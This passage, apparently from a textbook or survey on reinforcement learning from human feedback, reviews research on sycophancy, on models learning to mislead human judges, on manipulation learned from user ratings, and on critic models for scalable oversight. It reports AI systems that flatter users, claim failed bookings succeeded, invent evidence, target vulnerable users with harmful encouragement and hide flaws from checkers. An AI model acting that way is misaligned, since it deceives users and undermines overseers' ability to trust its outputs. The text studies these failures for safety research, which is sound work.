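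Developers can also give supervisors more information. Full inspections take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of them with many quicker judgments based on partial information. In the example, a supervisor who checked what the policy did, rather than only its log, could distinguish the two kinds of success that look the same in the logs. Supervisors could also ask the policy what it did, but this works only if they can get accurate answers.

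### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Supervisors can have all the relevant information and still favour the wrong answer, for example because it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues analysed how RLHF turns this preference into *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They focus on agreement with a false claim that the user has stated or implied.

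Their main theorem applies to any trait and follows in a few lines from the exact solution of the KL objective. Let g(y) be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) be the factor by which optimisation multiplies the output's probability. After rescaling, the trait's new rate is E_ref[g·w]/E_ref[w], where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's outputs. Subtracting the old rate, E_ref[g], gives

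change in rate = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w]

Cov_ref(g, w) is positive when outputs with the trait have a higher w on average than outputs without it. Since E_ref[w] is positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r̂/λ) among the reference policy's outputs.

Suppose that the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers have a reward of 1 and corrections a reward of 0. At λ = 1, w is e, or 2.72, for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36 and the average of w is 1.52, so the rate rises by 24 percentage points to 54%. At λ = 0.5 it reaches 76%. If corrections score 1 higher instead, the same optimisation makes the policy less sycophantic:

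| | Agreement scores 1 higher | Correction scores 1 higher | Correction usually scores higher, but a few agreeing answers score very highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| λ = 2 | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| λ = 1 | 54% | 14% | 31% |
| λ = 0.5 | 76% | 5% | 71% |

In the last column, every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, so weak optimisation favours corrections. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores and eventually favours the few charming answers that agree. A test under weak optimisation could therefore suggest that RLHF reduces sycophancy when stronger optimisation would increase it.

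The factor 0.3 × 0.7 also matters. If the reference policy agreed with the claim only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the rate to just 2.7% at λ = 1. A policy that corrects a false claim almost every time is therefore fairly well protected, unless optimisation is strong.

The theorem also applies to hidden error messages. In case 1 of the installation example, hiding errors looked better than showing them by a margin of 1. If a reference policy always attempts the installation and hides errors 5% of the time, RLHF raises that rate to 13% at λ = 1 and 74% at λ = 0.25. The KL penalty limits this increase but does not reverse it.

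### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction matter here, and for each such pair they consider the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average when the average of these log-odds is positive. If the fit is only approximate, a sufficiently large positive average still guarantees this.

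Most raters can favour agreement in most pairs without producing this bias. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, while 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so their average is slightly negative. The reward then favours corrections on average, because the strong preference for one correction outweighs the weak preferences against the other nine.

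Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, even if they don't believe the user's claim. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception. If so, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as chatbot users do when they give a reply a thumbs up. This last point is a conjecture that the paper's experiments don't test.

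Balancing the topics in the training data wouldn't remove a bias toward agreement. A rater who likes agreement will prefer an answer that supports a claim when the user believes it, and one that attacks the claim when the user doubts it. Both cases can teach the reward model to favor agreement, even if the data contain equal numbers of users who believe and doubt the claim.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and on those prompts optimisation would reinforce the user's error.

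They tested that prediction with best-of-n selection, after dividing the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher on average. As n grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour, particularly because they had measured the scores on answers from a different model. It is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model can also favour agreement when it has generalised wrongly from correct judgments, and the experiment didn't separate that error from the raters' own bias.

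### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty c from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r̂/λ) among the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ for the average among its corrections. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is

c = λ log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

When every agreeing answer scores 1 higher than every correction, c is exactly 1 and cancels the advantage. In the example with a few charming answers, c is 0.86 at λ = 0.5, even though the average agreeing answer scores below the average correction. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from RLHF. But the penalty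 only returns sycophancy to its original level, so a policy that started at 30% ends at 30%.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

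Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that limits average sycophancy across all prompts with false claims. Both versions need an automatic way to detect agreement. Users often only imply their views, and an answer can endorse them by what it leaves out, so any detector will make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Developers also have to know which claims are false, or they will penalise agreement with true ones. Where the raters share the user's misconception, developers would need to get that knowledge from another source.

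## Do models trained on human approval learn to mislead people?

In an early example, from the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The policy didn't need to know that anyone was watching, because training rewarded only approval, and trial and error turned up a hand position that people approved of. This one example doesn't show how often this happens, or whether language models do the same.

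### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

For a language model, an easy way to win approval may be to agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how far people's choices reward this. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 then described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. The last step was to fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the features make up the score:

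P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. αᵢ is the weight that the choices imply for that feature.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

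Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale, and also whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to HH-RLHF and two other datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
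|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a site that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. When the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points and HH-RLHF crowdworkers by 3, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.

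These results are evidence against the idea that raters generally like flattery. They don't contradict the earlier finding, because Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of agreement with the other features held constant, while the table compares whole answers. An agreeable answer may lose because it is worse in some other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on these choices. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and optimisation can amplify even a small preference.

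People might judge answers less accurately when the wrong one is well argued. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they told a model to agree with the user's mistake, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers without internet access then compared that answer with one that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder.

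The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Since the researchers had told the model writing those answers to agree, the experiment shows that judges can prefer persuasive falsehoods, but not whether RLHF teaches a model to write them.

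### Sycophancy in chatbots

Sharma and colleagues also tested five chatbots from 2023 (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and found that all were sycophantic. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

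The evidence that reinforcement learning caused sycophancy was mixed. Two kinds, biased praise and repeating the user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes and followed their wrong suggestions less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

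At a minimum, the reward model failed to remove the problem. In another test, it chose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample included a truthful answer that the reward model did not choose.

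Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with claims that did not deserve it. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, it was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 answers.

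Some of this sycophancy depends on the information the model is given about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users and messages were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often the models inappropriately agree with real people.

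Sycophancy can also come from AI feedback. In the same paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a judge's scores. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubric promoted the value and 36.9% when it promoted the opposite. They had chosen values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

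### Errors that became harder to spot

A policy can also mislead people who have no opinion for it to agree with, by making wrong answers look right. The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved of with what was correct.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues trained both models with PPO, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which.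 For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, made with no time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, the students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

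| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase of 18 to 24 points means that its wrong answers became more convincing, not that it failed different questions. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

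The judges had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests when judging the trained model's programs. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three cases, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

The trained reading model got better at defending wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant, and it could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied on tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's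 program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Three minutes is very little time, however, to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is nearly 4,000 words and would take most people about a quarter of an hour. The judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if they had more time. Still, many people who rate chatbots are also in a hurry. The reward model trained on untimed judgments also misled the later judges about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes, so giving the original evaluators more time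 was not enough.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because no human judgments went into the training. Results on the two easy tests correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63), so the tests were a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer. Still, the experiment shows only what happens when a policy learns to pass a superficial check that people also use, not what it would have learned from a reward model trained on the students' own verdicts.

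It is also uncertain how the results extend to larger models. A more capable policy can solve more of the problems and so earn approval honestly, but it may also argue better for its wrong answers.

### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot users can give answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which supplies far more feedback than paid raters can, at no cost. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from these ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds, using a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

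In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar hidden error message, and their theory predicts this result. Sometimes the model tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, or carried on asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted approval for them.

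Much of this follows from the design, since Williams and colleagues set up users who would reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that such feedback isn't representative, but think it plausible that a minority of users would give it. It was less predictable that the model, which had already had safety training, would learn these behaviours within a few rounds.

Most worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. However, these users were probably easier to recognise than real vulnerable users, because the researchers had asked a language model to write backgrounds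 implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into training and using a language model to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but they sometimes led the trained model to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

A few months later, OpenAI reported a related problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

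The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

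Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval had helped train the model and then justify its release. Casper and colleagues had warned that training and evaluation can share errors in this way.

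This episode involved a widely used product, so it can't be attributed to a small model or simulated users. It is weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also credits another reward signal with restraining sycophancy, which suggests that the choice and weighting of feedback matter a great deal.

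### Misleading people without intending to

A model could produce any of these results without intending to deceive. It may give a misleading false answer because it has represented the truth but says something else, because it has got the facts wrong, or because training has made its claims insensitive to the facts. The person misled is no better off if the model made an honest mistake, but the remedy may be different.

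Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for insensitivity to the facts. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They tested a shopping assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, before and after RLHF that trained it for user satisfaction. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about whether the cheapest product had it. The table gives the share of answers claiming that it did:

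| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The link between the information and the claims, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. They concluded that it had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. They propose measuring this with an index:

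index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

A model scores 1 on the index if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. An honest model and a consistent liar both score near 0, because their claims depend on what they believe. A high score therefore indicates indifference to the truth rather than systematic lying. The index relies on accurate estimates of belief, and a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not reveal what influenced its sales pitch.

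*Machine Bullshit* used language models to classify the assistant's claims about products and to label rhetorical forms such as empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. Liang and colleagues checked the rhetoric labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 people. The model matched the majority of people 70–90% of the time, but the people agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The results on product claims are more reliable, since it is much easier to judge whether an answer claims that a phone supports 5G than whether its rhetoric is empty. Neither measurement shows whether users believed the claims.

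Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried to separate deception from honest error. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to argue for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger language model played the juror, and the reward was how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three rounds of argument. The study rewarded persuasion instead of approval, so it is not RLHF, but it isolates one way a policy can earn approval, by being believed whether or not it is right.

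Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor could find invented evidence by checking the arguments against the list. With a juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, training increased the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also became more common in two settings the models hadn't been trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

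Wei and colleagues then showed invented claims to the models and asked whether the claims were true. They call a claim deception if the model that made it recognises it as unsupported, and hallucination if the model accepts it. They found both. Later versions of the models were worse at recognising the same inventions, and all versions did worse when answering in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. Training therefore seems to have made the models invent more evidence and weakened their ability to recognise it as invented. However, a model's later answer is only indirect evidence of what it represented while it was arguing.

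As in most of these experiments, no people did the judging. The same language model played the juror and audited the arguments, so its weaknesses could have affected both the training and the measurements. Logical argument was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so were invention and misrepresentation, and the reward did not favour the honest methods.

Not every comparison finds that preference training makes models less honest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public versions of two models, Tülu-3 and MiroThinker, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. It measured how often they responded to harmful requests with answers that looked harmful but were deliberately useless. The rate was slightly higher before DPO, but the difference was not significant. This behaviour differs from misleading an ordinary user,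 and DPO on a fixed dataset gives a model less opportunity than reinforcement learning does to discover what fools its judges.

The uncertainty about intent makes misleading outputs harder to detect. An earlier detector, which uses a model's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. Their model may have had no internal signal of deception, or the detector may have failed to pick it up.

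It also affects which remedies are likely to work. Wei and colleagues taught models to recognise invented evidence as false, which should help if they invent it only because they fail to recognise this. The models' recognition became almost perfect, but they used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each such tactic cut their number by more than half, though it also made the models considerably less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. To apply the penalty, the auditor needed the list of evidence for every case.

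## How can RLHF train models that help supervisors find errors?

Supervisors rarely have a list of evidence like the one the auditor used in the simulated trials. Developers can instead give them a *critic*, a model trained to describe flaws in an output in terms a supervisor can check. People can recognize a useful criticism more easily than they can write a formula for usefulness, so RLHF is well suited to training critics too. Research on critics is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise work that people cannot reliably judge unaided.

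### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues set out the general plan, *recursive reward modelling*, in 2018. The user first trains a model, A₁, with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge the outputs of a second model, A₂, which is learning a harder task. A₂ helps to train A₃, and so on. At each step the reward model learns from human judgments, which people make with the previous model's help. That help could be a summary, background information, an analysis of the new model's internal workings, or the answer to a smaller question split off by the user.

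One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Comparing two novels would take a rater days. Helper models could summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop, check the grammar and comment on the prose, and each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. In another example, a model runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper model checks that it did the experiments correctly and reported them accurately. Human peer reviewers already do this for papers they could not have written.

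The plan works only if each helper has a simpler and narrower task than the model it helps to judge. Together, the helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them evaluates dialogue, the novelist model's dialogue can get worse without reducing its reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out.

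Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each step adds new errors to 2% of judgments and also passes on m times the error rate of the step before. The error rate never exceeds 4% if m is 0.5, but it reaches 26% after five steps if m is 1.5. They hope to keep errors from growing by using several helpers at once or training helpers to look for each other's mistakes. The user also does a smaller share of the work at every step, and so has fewer chances to notice if these methods fail.

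### Is a stated flaw easier to check?

Critics are a simple kind of helper. The case for them assumes that checking a claimed error is easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer looking for a bug in a 200-line program may have to understand every line and how the lines interact. But if a critic flags line 140 as failing when the list is empty, the reviewer can check by running the program on an empty list.

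Leike and colleagues connect this premise to the theory of computation. No known method can quickly find, in every network, a round trip that visits each point exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Ordinary RLHF resembles a search for an output x that passes the user's check, φ(x). Adding a critic changes the problem to

find an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every objection y

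The policy proposes x, the critic looks for an objection that defeats it, and the user has to consider only that objection. This is a much stronger test if the critic finds the best objection and the user can tell whether it succeeds, but in practice either condition may fail. Confirming one flaw is enough to show that an output is flawed, but an output may still be flawed when the critic finds nothing.

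Criticism is not always easier to assess than the work it criticizes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of advice on climate change, which may depend on difficult economic questions, and the answers to those may depend on predictions about the climate. An objection to such advice could be as hard to assess as the advice itself.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of the premise on people. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them multiple-choice questions from five Chinese examinations, with 64 questions in each set. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two of these answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and chose an answer of their own. A third group did the same after also seeing two critiques. To allow for the extra work behind the later judgments, the researchers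 compared them with majority votes that took about as much effort in total as the third stage:

| Examination | Direct answer | Critique of answers | Critique of critiques | Vote among direct answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
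| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage on all five examinations, and critiques of critiques took less time than direct answers on four of them. People therefore judged better when they could see other people's reasoning. There is much less evidence that critiquing critiques is better than collecting more critiques. With equal effort, its advantage was 4 percentage points in mathematics and under 3 points on the other examinations, including zero in Chinese reading. One question is worth 1.6 points, so even the mathematics advantage amounts to about three questions. The recursive part of the plan also needs models that can critique critiques, and Wen, Lou and colleagues found that current models were notably weak at this.

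### Summarising books that the raters had not read

OpenAI tried an early form of recursive reward modelling on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words, although it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Length was also a problem for raters, who would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback from raters who had read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

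They divided the task instead. A program cut each book into sections and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time in the first part of the book, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was roughly a fifth to a tenth as long as the text it condensed. At every level the model also saw summaries of the preceding text to help it follow the story.

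Wu and colleagues trained the model much as Stiennon and colleagues had, with demonstrations followed by RLHF. A rater working on a long stretch of the book had help, reading summaries from the level below instead of the original pages. A model trained on an easier version of the same task had written those summaries.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which it had seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but they were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

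The project also tested comparisons against demonstrations more fairly than the Reddit experiment had, because the same trained people supplied both. On short sections of books, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. So comparisons have an advantage of their own, at least once a model can do the task reasonably well.

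Errors accumulated in this experiment. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level because they included mistakes from every level beneath them. If each of three levels keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail has a 51% chance of surviving. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model received only part of the chapter and summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level would have seen the proposal in the input and had no reason to object to a summary that repeated it.

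Some important facts may never reach the upper levels of the tree of summaries. A clue in a mystery can look trivial until the last chapter, and a growing resentment may consist of details that are each too small to mention. Wu and colleagues also had difficulty training at the higher levels. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on its first branch, and their final model was noticeably worse than the one before.

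### Critics trained by imitation

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise summaries instead of dividing them into parts. Each summary answered a question about a story or article, such as where it was set. For one story about a quiet king, the model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game. The training used no reinforcement learning; people wrote critiques of the model's answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The same model also learned to write answers, judge whether an answer had a flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful and revise answers.

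In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half the time they worked alone, and otherwise they also saw eight critiques from the model, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was. With this help they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On summaries written by the model, unaided people found something to criticise in 54% of them and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average score of 4.9.

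People might have listed more flaws partly because they accepted criticisms that were wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked some of their contractors to write misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Other people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques to help them. The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

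People who had help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Many of the additional criticisms were also of minor faults, though people found more major and critical ones too. The task was not very hard, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks. A critic trained only to copy people's critiques is also unlikely to write one that none of those people would have written, and supervisors most need help with the flaws that nobody would have noticed.

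### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A model can help a supervisor only with flaws that it describes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that they didn't describe. They gave a model two of its own answers to the same question and compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote critiques of each answer, a person judged whether the criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the answer with the less serious criticism won.

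On summaries, the model's own estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, even though a person had thrown out the invalid critiques. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not express. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise. But the gap between detecting and stating flaws in summaries stayed about the same as the models grew.

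Among the artificial tasks, the model's estimates also beat its critiques on a logic puzzle, but its critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading test. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers are often flawed, and so predict a flaw without having found one. This might explain part of the gap on summaries.

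If the gap is real, developers could show supervisors the model's estimate as a warning. But a supervisor who sees only "80% likely to be flawed" must either trust the number or search for the flaw without help. A policy could also exploit the gap by producing outputs whose flaws the critic detects but can't explain.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI later tried to measure the gap for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors planted bugs in some programs, and the researchers trained separate models to classify programs as altered or unaltered. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's verdict is therefore a poor measure of everything a model could detect, and the researchers left measuring the size of the gap to future work.

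### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

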